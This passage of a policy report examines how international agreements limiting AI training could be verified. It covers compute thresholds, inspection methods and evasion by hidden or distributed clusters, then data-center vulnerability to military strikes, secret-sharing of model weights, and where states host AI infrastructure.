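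*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could learn how many chips exist. Hidden data centers may be hard to detect, and several may be able to train one model together.

### What Article V would require

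The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

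The draft limits the number of operations, or single calculations, used to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would start slightly below the scale of leading models in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

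Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to find every "covered chip cluster" and put it in a declared site. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s and its chips are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together. Each government would also give the coalition's technical body a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers.

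A government that wanted to move chips would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the body could tell it to merge some of them.

Article V would probably leave most AI chips where they are, because a fairly small number of sites hold the vast majority of them. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership if they accepted outside monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move into bigger facilities, and their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

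The 120-day deadline looks too short for the smallest clusters. In the drafters' own timetable, authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding those between 16 and 100 takes two years.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because of how long a group that size would take to reach the training limits. They assume that chips use a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic and achieve half their maximum speed. An H100 then does about 989 trillion useful operations per second, and 16 of them would need:

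10^22 / (16 × 989 × 10^12) = 632,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

10^24 / (16 × 989 × 10^12) = 63.2 million seconds, or about two years

The owner of an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore reach the lower limit in a week, but would need two years to reach the ban. The threshold of sixteen H100s is also a compromise. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists, and smaller clusters would be harder to find. The drafters think the threshold might still have to fall to eight.

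Better training methods would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could match the ability of today's 10^24-operation run with about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, which would take 16 chips 81 days. To keep the original two-year delay, the coalition would have to lower the limit to fewer than two chips. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, although policing that research would be much harder than policing a building.

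### One percent of a large site

Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors have counted every one. The operator secretly uses 1 percent of them, or 1,000 chips, to train a banned model. On the same assumptions, they would reach the limit in:

10^24 / (1,000 × 989 × 10^12) = 1.01 million seconds, or about 12 days

The count would still be correct, because chips can be used to break the agreement without leaving the building. In the 90 days between register updates, those 1,000 chips could finish seven such runs, and the whole site could finish one in less than three hours.

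Inspectors therefore need to account for the chips' work very precisely. In a year the site can do about 3.1 × 10^27 operations, so a banned run takes up only 0.03 percent of its capacity. Inspectors who could account for 99.9 percent of the work might still miss three banned runs a year. Inspectors at large plutonium plants have a similar problem, because a small percentage error can hide enough plutonium for a bomb. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same run would take up about 3 percent of the year's capacity and be much easier to notice. But the country would then need 100 such sites to hold the same number of chips.

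### How inspectors could check what the chips are doing

Article VII of the draft calls for continuous checks at declared sites and lists possible methods without specifying which to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, examines most of the same methods in more detail.

**Perimeter monitoring.** A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants without entering the plants. Inspectors at a data center could likewise stop chips from leaving and measure the site's electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside. These measurements show roughly how hard the chips are working, but a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026)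 notes that no published study has measured how often power readings would raise false alarms. Software given data on both power use and activity inside the chips has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

**Network measurements.** Chips training a model together usually exchange far more data than chips running a trained model. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the updates that training requires. This method would not require inspectors to see any code, and the equipment would need only small changes. But on the assumptions above, a single group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three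 months, so enforcing MIRI's later limit would require smaller groups or an additional check inside each group.

Inspectors could also attach taps that copy the data passing between chips, then compare the copies with the work the operator has declared. Baker and colleagues think taps could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around them. Researchers still have to work out how to tell from the copied data that a cluster did only the declared work.

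**Re-running samples of work.** The operator keeps a log of what the chips did and saves the model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick entries at random, repeat that work on computers both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. If 1 percent of the entries are false, checking 300 gives a good chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95 percent

A banned run would take 0.03 percent of the large site's work. If only that share of entries were false, inspectors would have to check about 10,000 entries to have the same chance of finding a false one.

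A log could also leave out work even if every entry is true. Inspectors would need to show that the logged work adds up to everything the chips could have done, perhaps by comparing it with power readings. Chips never reach their maximum speed in practice, and it is hard to say how close a given program should come. If an operator claims 48 percent of the maximum but achieves 50, the difference is 4 percent of the site's work, or the output of 4,000 chips, which is enough for a banned run every three days. Baker and colleagues list estimating a program's expected speed among the unsolved problems, along with detecting programs written to fool the re-run.

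**On-chip mechanisms.** The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A stronger design would put a separate processor next to the chip in an enclosure that reveals or reacts to tampering. The processor could record what the chip does, or stop the chip unless the owner renews a license.

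Estimates of how long this would take vary. Ansari cites 18 months to four years to develop an on-chip meter, and another four years for enough new chips to have it. Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that could withstand covert attacks by a state to take two to five years to develop, but think adding them to existing chips might take only one or two years if authorities already know where the chips are. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the separate processor in under two years, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed such devices as needing basic development.

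| Method | What inspectors could learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Which chips are there and whether they are switched off | Usable now |
| Power and heat measurements | Roughly how hard the site is working | Usable now, but weak at identifying training |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That separate groups cannot easily train together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
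| Network taps | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | Needs new equipment and research |
| Re-running samples | Whether the operator's log is true | Needs research and jointly trusted computers |
| On-chip mechanisms | What each chip has done | Probably years away |

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods and found that those a treaty would need most were generally the least developed. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic, and outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

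Where checks are inadequate, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. A shutdown is much easier to verify, so a strict agreement could be workable before the better methods are ready. But shutting down the chips could halt many ordinary AI services for years, which would make governments less willing to sign.

These methods are mainly meant to detect the training of new models. It is harder to tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as research toward superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought models were probably not yet capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Developers have since released stronger models.

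### Chips that nobody declares

A government could declare some of its chips and hide the rest. Large clusters are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

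Clusters in the middle of this range are the most worrying. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only about 0.7 megawatts, excluding cooling, and could finish a banned run in 12 days. Detecting it within a month, the IAEA's goal for a loss of plutonium, would be too late to stop the run.

For smaller clusters, the drafters would rely on sales records, interviews with data center technicians, payments to owners who hand in their chips, and undercover operations against smugglers. These methods should work reasonably well against companies and individuals whose government wants to find them. A government that is hiding its own chips will not investigate itself, so other countries would need intelligence, informants and inspections.

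Inspectors would also start with an uncertain total. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 clusters of 1,000 chips. Just as inspectors in South Africa had to reconstruct how much HEU the country had made, chip inspectors would have to trace chips through black-market sales. New chips would be easier to track, because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for producing them. The draft calls for tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. However, China's own chip industry is growing, so new chips may become harder to track.

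If one country suspected another of hiding a cluster, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the request's approval, and would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the coalition's executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. That would put pressure on a government to agree, but if it still refused, the other countries would not know what was in the building.

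An undeclared cluster of AI chips would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what the chips were for. The same would be true of plutonium found outside a single permitted store.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also divide its chips among sites that are each too small to require declaration. This used to be impractical because chips training one model had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine what their copies have learned, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

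*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what this would cost a developer determined to evade MIRI's limits. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, assumed that each site stayed below 16 H100-equivalents, had a 100-megabit connection and could run for about two years.

| Size of training run | Estimated hardware cost | Equivalent run at a single, well-designed site |
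|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | About 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | About 6 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | About 2 × 10^25 |

The first row exceeds its target slightly because Rahman's cheapest arrangement did more than 10^24 operations. Breaking the draft's ban would cost no more than a large house in an expensive city, but the last column shows that the method becomes inefficient at large scale. Small sites have limited memory, so they must train a smaller model than is ideal, and combining many copies wastes some of the work. A $3.8 billion network would produce a model no better than one from a normal run a fifth the size.

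The larger figures are untested. The biggest published run of this kind used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the draft's ban threshold and 1/200 of the figure in the last row. Rahman took several efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and applied them to up to 250 times as many. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data. Rahman is confident that distributed runs could exceed the legal thresholds, but much less confident about the exact figures above 10^26.

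One reply is to limit memory as well as computing power. Some chips have a lot of memory for their computing power, so a site under a limit on computing power alone could hold a much larger model. Rahman proposed capping undeclared sites at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues have since added this cap to their draft. According to the simulation, the cap would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about 50 percent and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, but it would not stop someone with a large budget.

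More sites require more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them might become a whistleblower. Rahman therefore rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, which can punish informants and are harder for a foreign program to reach. Monitoring internet traffic would help very little, because the data is encrypted and a site may send less of it than a busy household. Inspecting one site might lead inspectors to others, but training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some sites, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at about the same time.

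A chip registry with location checks might do better. Trusted computers in known places would send a chip coded messages and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari thinks a software version could be ready fairly soon, but owners of existing chips could refuse the update. Rahman rates this combination as only moderately effective against a state, but rates no other measure higher. The ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested the measures against a real attempt at evasion.

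The draft would also ban research on training methods that make this easier. The ban could slow further progress, but much of the work is already public, including an improved method that Google published in 2026.

### Letting inspectors into a sealed building

An SL5 site is meant to keep out spies from the most capable states, but under MIRI's draft the inspectors would come from those same states. Tapping the network would give an inspector the access a spy would want, because the data passing between chips can reveal parts of the model.

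Re-running work creates an even bigger risk. The inspectors' computers would need the code, the training data and a saved copy of the weights. A developer that had spent years reducing the number of copies of its weights would have to make a new one and put it on a machine it did not fully control.

MIRI's draft would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training site. But it would require governments to give the coalition's technical body saved copies of models from monitored runs whenever the body asked for them, and the body would have to share everything it received with the United States and China. Read literally, this could entitle each of those two governments to copies of the other's models. The models would be fairly small, since the draft bans larger runs, but a government that had paid for SL5 sites would be unlikely to accept the clause as written.

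The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer visits by foreigners. The drafters had military and intelligence data centers in mind, and they admit that other countries may think the exception unfair. The exception could also weaken the agreement where it matters most, because a government would probably want the same treatment for its leading AI company, whose chips are among those most capable of carrying out a banned training run.

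*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests visiting only the largest clusters and opening randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Suppose 100,000 chips are in 1,000 racks, and the operator has tampered with the equipment in ten of them. Inspectors who opened 260 racks would have a 95 percent chance of opening at least one of the ten. They would see some hardware but no weights or code. The method works only if inspectors can recognize tampering and the monitoring equipment is reliable, and most of that equipment does not exist yet.

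A third possibility is to analyze the sensitive data in a sealed room at the site, on computers that both sides have examined beforehand. The only information to leave the room would be whether the work matched what was declared. This resembles the information barriers designed for plutonium from warheads, but it would have to handle far more complicated data. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues say they still have to be built.

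Security measures can sometimes make inspection easier. Scher and Thiergart (who later co-wrote the SL5 draft) suggest that if a model's weights cannot leave a data center, inspectors can monitor all its activity there. RAND's proposed data centers for running finished models would also give inspectors less to check, because the software would rarely change. A research site that changes its code every day would be much harder to inspect.

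Baker and colleagues want the equipment tested in pilot programs, and by teams that try to defeat it, before governments depend on it. A data center that runs only an older model would be a sensible place to start, because a failed experiment there would reveal little sensitive information.

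## What new risks does concentration create?

A few large sites are easier to guard and inspect than many small ones, but an enemy who hits one of them destroys more. Some proposals for AI agreements treat this vulnerability as useful, because if one government cheated, the others could disable the chips. Concentration also gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the remaining sites.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

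On March 1, 2026, Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks with drone strikes that hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the biggest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

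AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones" with separate power, cooling and networks, so the region can keep working if one zone fails. The Iranian strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. They damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Several large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. Still, the outages were local and limited, unlike some earlier AWS software failures that spread around the world, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

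AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. AWS had advised this after the first strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

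The zones in an AWS region are all within 100 kilometers of each other. That is far enough apart to keep one fire or power cut from disabling them all, but a war could still hit every zone. The guards, fences and cameras that AWS designed to keep out intruders cannot stop a missile, so a building that is well protected against theft can still be easy to destroy.

Iran soon threatened a much larger project, Stargate UAE. The Emirati company G42 is building the $30 billion, 1-gigawatt data center with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies as the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. In an April video that singled out Stargate UAE, an Iranian military spokesman threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of technology companies with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre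 in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In October, Mohsen Rezaei of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened data centers and AI facilities across the region if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026).

The UAE seems likely to spread the rest of the campus over several sites. Unnamed sources told Reuters that officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that construction had generally continued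 on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, although insurance costs had risen sharply.

### Backing up weights in pieces

AWS customers who had backups elsewhere could start again. An AI company can back up its model weights in the same way, but every full backup is another copy that could be stolen.

Cryptographers have a way around this called secret sharing, which Shamir (1979) described in *How to Share a Secret*. It splits a secret into several shares so that, for example, any three of five are enough to recover it but any two are useless. Suppose the secret is the number 7. A computer picks two other numbers at random, say 4 and 2, and writes the formula:

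y = 7 + 4x + 2x²

It then gives each of five sites one point on this curve. For x = 1 to 5, the values of y are 13, 23, 37, 55 and 77. Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three sites can work out the formula and read off the 7. Many such curves pass through any two points, so two sites cannot tell which is right. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

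Each share made this way is as large as the secret, which is wasteful for a one-terabyte file. Krawczyk (1993), in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, suggested encrypting the file first and using secret sharing only for the short key. The owner then splits the encrypted file into five pieces, with enough redundancy that any three can rebuild it. Each site stores about a third of a terabyte and one share of the key.

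Suppose each of five sites has a 1 percent chance each year of losing what it holds to thieves, and a separate 1 percent chance of losing it to fire or attack. Suppose also that the sites are independent, as in the simple model of nuclear theft. If each site has a full copy, the chance that thieves get the weights from at least one is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent. If the sites have shares, thieves need at least three:

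10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ = 0.00000985

Suppose a model's weights are split into five shares at five sites, any three shares are enough to rebuild the model, and each site independently has a 1 percent chance of having its share stolen. The chance that a thief gets at least three shares is about 0.001 percent, because there are ten ways to choose three sites and a one-in-a-million chance of theft at all three. If each site also has a 1 percent chance of losing its share, the chance of losing the model is the same, because the owner can't rebuild it if three of the five shares are gone.

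| Backup | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of losing the model |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 1% | 1% |
| Five full copies | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |
| Five shares, any three sufficient | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Shares are much safer from theft than full copies, and the risk of losing the model stays tiny. But both results depend heavily on the sites being independent. A 0.1 percent annual chance that a single software flaw exposes three sites would raise the total risk of theft to about 0.101 percent a year, roughly 100 times what it would be if the sites were independent. The chance of a war reaching three sites would raise the risk of loss in the same way. The owner should put the shares far apart and avoid using the same contractor and software at every site.

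Thieves can also collect shares over several years. The owner will notice if a site burns down and can replace its share, but may never learn that somebody has copied one. Over ten years, each share has a 9.6 percent chance of being stolen, and the chance that thieves collect at least three rises to about 0.75 percent. The owner can stop thieves from combining shares stolen in different years by issuing new shares of the key every year and making the sites delete the old ones, since only shares from the same year can be used together to recover the key. The ten-year risk then falls to about 0.01 percent.

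Secret sharing does not protect a model in use, because the chips running it need complete copies of the weights. It is most useful for a backup, or for a dangerous model that the developer has taken out of service but does not want to delete.

### Chips have no backup copies

A company that loses its chips has to buy more or wait for repairs. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, and each site has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year. If all the chips are at one site, the company has a 1 percent chance of losing them all that year. If it splits them equally among five independent sites, it has a 4.9 percent chance of losing at least one site but almost no chance of losing all five. The average loss is 1,000 chips a year either way. Spreading the chips out therefore protects the company from losing them all at once, but it reduces the average loss only if enemies are less interested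 in the smaller sites.

The company could also keep spare chips in a warehouse. 20,000 spare H100s would cost about $620 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, and they would soon be out of date. If an agreement limited AI training, inspectors would have to watch the spares too.

Replacing chips may be especially hard for a country under sanctions. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones attacked data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. One strike started a fire and shut down a site that housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). A week later, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that smoke and fire had probably damaged all three machines. It said that cleaning them could take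 months and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

Yandex disputes this. On October 26 it said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has reasons to play down the damage, but the specialists who made the earlier assessment could only infer what had happened inside. Even by Yandex's account, the machines were still offline more than two weeks after the fire.

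These attacks are a reason to spread chips out, but each new site brings more staff who might steal and another building to guard. A developer can ease this tradeoff by keeping only its most dangerous model at a few sites and running the others at many. If an enemy destroyed those few sites, the developer could restore the weights from shares and run them on chips at another site, provided one was secure enough.

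### Sites that rivals can disable

Most owners want to make their data centers harder to attack, but some people who worry about superintelligence would prefer that data centers stay vulnerable to attack, at least by other governments.

MIRI's draft treaty would gather most AI chips in declared sites, partly so that if a government broke or left the agreement, the others would know where its chips were and could disable them before it trained anything dangerous. The draft allows "protective actions" against a country developing superintelligence, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

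Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think something similar could work without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that a country close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals so much that they would sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. A government that expected this would have little reason to start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want data centers to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and governments to make clear in advance what would provoke one.

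A very large training run would plausibly give rivals who knew about it weeks to protest and threaten before they had to act. On the assumptions used earlier for inspections, 100,000 H100s would need about 117 days for a run of 10^27 operations. If a rival's data center can be disabled later, a government may also tolerate it rather than feel it has to attack now.

Staying vulnerable on purpose also has a Cold War precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against ballistic missiles, partly because each feared that good defenses would tempt the other to attack first or build more missiles.

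### Why a vulnerable site might tempt an attacker

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on some of their land-based missiles. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because one or two incoming warheads can destroy all ten. In a crisis, each side therefore had a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never came into force.

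A large data center is a tempting target for the same reason. Suppose an attack on any one site has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. If a country keeps all its AI chips at one site, a rival has an 80 percent chance of destroying them all. If the chips are spread across 20 sites and the attacks succeed or fail independently, that chance falls to 0.8^20, or about 1 percent, and four sites survive on average. The single site is therefore much more tempting to a rival that hopes to end the competition with one attack.

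In one respect, comparing AI sites to missiles overstates the danger. A country that lost its missiles in a first strike could not use them to retaliate, but one that lost its data centers would still have its army. An attacker would therefore have to expect retaliation, perhaps against its own data centers. The comparison would fit better if the AI in those data centers ran the country's defenses or helped it carry out cyberattacks.

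Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that threatening to attack a rival's AI projects is less stable than nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, but under mutual assured AI malfunction, a government has to attack before its rival succeeds and so must decide when the rival is getting too close. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this would be hard to judge. A government that counts chips might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake ordinary work for a dangerous project and bomb it.

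Fear of an attack could also push governments to do what an agreement is meant to prevent, such as hiding or burying their chips, or trying to finish a project before anyone can stop it. The UAE's ideas about underground buildings and air defenses are a sensible response to Iranian drones, but these defenses would also make it harder for a treaty partner to disable a site. A government can't leave a site open to attack by responsible countries without exposing it to others. Iran's strikes on AWS were retaliation in a war, not an attempt to stop superintelligence.

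A better arrangement would let other governments stop the chips without destroying them. For example, the chips might need a license that expires every month unless a joint body renews it. The owner could then protect the building against drones and thieves while its partners kept a way to shut it down. But those partners, or a hacker who gained control of the licensing, could turn off the owner's hospital software as well as its AI research. Chips with licenses that a determined state could not bypass are also probably years away. Until then, an agreement that depends on keeping sites vulnerable would have to be enforced mostly by sabotage and bombing, which makes it a poor substitute for inspections.

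### One national project or several?

The owner of a consolidated site may misuse what is inside, even if nobody attacks or robs it. The danger is greatest if a government merges its country's leading AI companies into a single project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.

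In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research nonprofit Forethought concluded that a single project would probably be a bad idea because it would concentrate too much power. It was uncertain how a single project would affect security and the race with China.

A single AI project would be a more valuable target than one of several, and rivals might start attacking it sooner and try harder. But it would also have fewer systems and people to protect, and the government would probably help. Aschenbrenner (2024), who wants the American government to lead the work, argues in *Situational Awareness* that private startups cannot keep superintelligence safe from foreign spies.

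Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have an independent 5 percent chance a year of losing their best model to thieves. The chance that at least one does is 14.3 percent. Merging them into a single project would therefore make theft less likely unless thieves became almost three times as likely to succeed against it as against any one company. However, the single project's model might be much better than any of the three, in which case its theft would do more harm. Forethought also points out that the government could help several companies improve their security without merging them, which might reduce each one's risk enough to make the merger unnecessary.

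Three companies that compete with each other have a reason to skip safety tests. A merger would remove that reason, but it is much less clear whether it would calm the race with China. If three equal companies pooled their chips, the project would have three times the computing power of each company. One estimate is that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, so the extra computing power would be equal to about a year of progress. The project could spend that year on safety, or it could go faster. China might respond by pooling its own chips, especially if American officials compared their project to the one that built the atomic bomb. A merger could also slow the work, because government projects can be bureaucratic and a monopoly has less reason to hurry.

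People who try to seize a country normally need help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently capable AI could replace much of this help. They are particularly worried about a few leaders having exclusive access to the best AI, and about systems built to be loyal to one person. If several companies have comparable models, some of them might notice a plot or help others resist it. Consolidating into one project would weaken this check, because nobody outside it would have an equally good model.

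Supporters of a single project reply that a democratic government is already subject to courts, elections and a legislature, while a company's chief executive may answer only to a board. Several projects also mean several leaders who might try to misuse their AI. This argument is fair in ordinary times, but it is weaker if the project's leaders are trying to escape those checks, or if the work is so secret that judges and legislators don't know what to ask about.

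A country can consolidate buildings without consolidating control, so supporters of a single project and supporters of several agree more than they seem to. The American nuclear weapons program did this to some extent. The government owned the plutonium, but in 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos. An AI equivalent would be a government-guarded site where several companies kept their models in separate enclaves, each with its own staff and keys. The companies would share the cost of the guards, and none could read another's weights. The site would still be a very valuable target for thieves, and an enemy could destroy all the enclaves at once.

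The companies would also depend on whoever commanded the guards. Secret sharing could limit that power. The developer could divide the five shares of a model's key among itself, a regulator, a court, a legislative committee and an independent auditor, instead of among five storage sites. At least three of them would have to agree before the chips could decrypt the weights and start the model. The chips would have to require the key again at regular intervals, because otherwise a single approval would last forever.

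This would make it harder for a president or a chief executive to use the model alone, but only if neither could easily replace the keyholders. The chips would also have to resist physical tampering by a government with full access to the building, which no commercial AI chip can yet be trusted to do.

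## Which states would host the data centers, and on what terms?

The government with full access to a data center may not be the developer's own. American companies run AI data centers in many countries, and each one depends on the host state's laws, police and power grid. Keeping the weights of the strongest models at home would avoid this dependence, but developers have several reasons to build abroad.

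### Why companies build abroad

One reason to put some computing capacity abroad is the shortage of electricity in the United States. About 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years for power, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the same delays but notes that the United States still gets power to new sites faster than most countries. American developers are also building their own power plants next to data centers. The shortage therefore doesn't show that the strongest models have to go abroad.

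Customers also want fast answers. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a data center 10,000 kilometers away adds at least a tenth of a second to each request and reply. That delay hardly matters if the model takes ten seconds to write its answer, but it matters more for a voice assistant, or for software that calls the model 200 times to finish one job and so loses 20 seconds. Training has no customers waiting for answers, and Brookings considers it far less dependent on location.

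Some governments require certain data, such as medical or bank records, to stay in the country. A foreign AI company can comply by running its model in a local data center, but it then has to keep a complete copy of the weights there. These laws can therefore add a site from which the weights could be stolen, even if they were written only to regulate data.

Other governments want AI capacity on their own soil so that nobody can cut them off. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia define AI sovereignty as how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They compare importing AI to buying combat aircraft that a country can't build itself, because the supplier can stop deliveries, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Hosting a data center solves only part of this problem if the chips and the model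 both come from abroad.

### What a host state could do

Many new AI data centers will be outside the West. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS based partly on interviews with security experts, predicts that these will be especially vulnerable to attack. The report recommends a security standard for AI data centers that governments could also make a condition of exporting chips.

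The Brookings paper focuses more on what the host itself might do. A host may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and even a close ally's laws may conflict with American interests. A host with a large share of American AI capacity would also have leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because moving the data centers would be slow and expensive. The paper, the first in a series, doesn't yet estimate how likely any of this is. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centers abroad.

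A host could also seize the chips, pressure local employees, send in inspectors or cut off the electricity. It could use seized chips immediately, but it couldn't use encrypted weights without the developer's key. Encryption doesn't protect against a power cut, and it offers less protection against an employee whom the host's police have threatened. The host could also let a rival country's companies build the networks or power equipment that the data center relies on.

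The host state's leverage depends on how much of a company's computing power is on its territory. A company with 5 percent of its chips in one country can refuse an unreasonable demand and, at worst, lose 5 percent of its computing power. With 40 percent there, it would probably have to negotiate. Keeping the share small does not prevent theft of model weights, because a thief needs only one copy, and a small data center can hold it.

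A developer that reserves its strongest model for internal use could therefore keep that model at home and run only weaker ones abroad. Brookings also asks which assets and workloads could go to which countries, and on what conditions.

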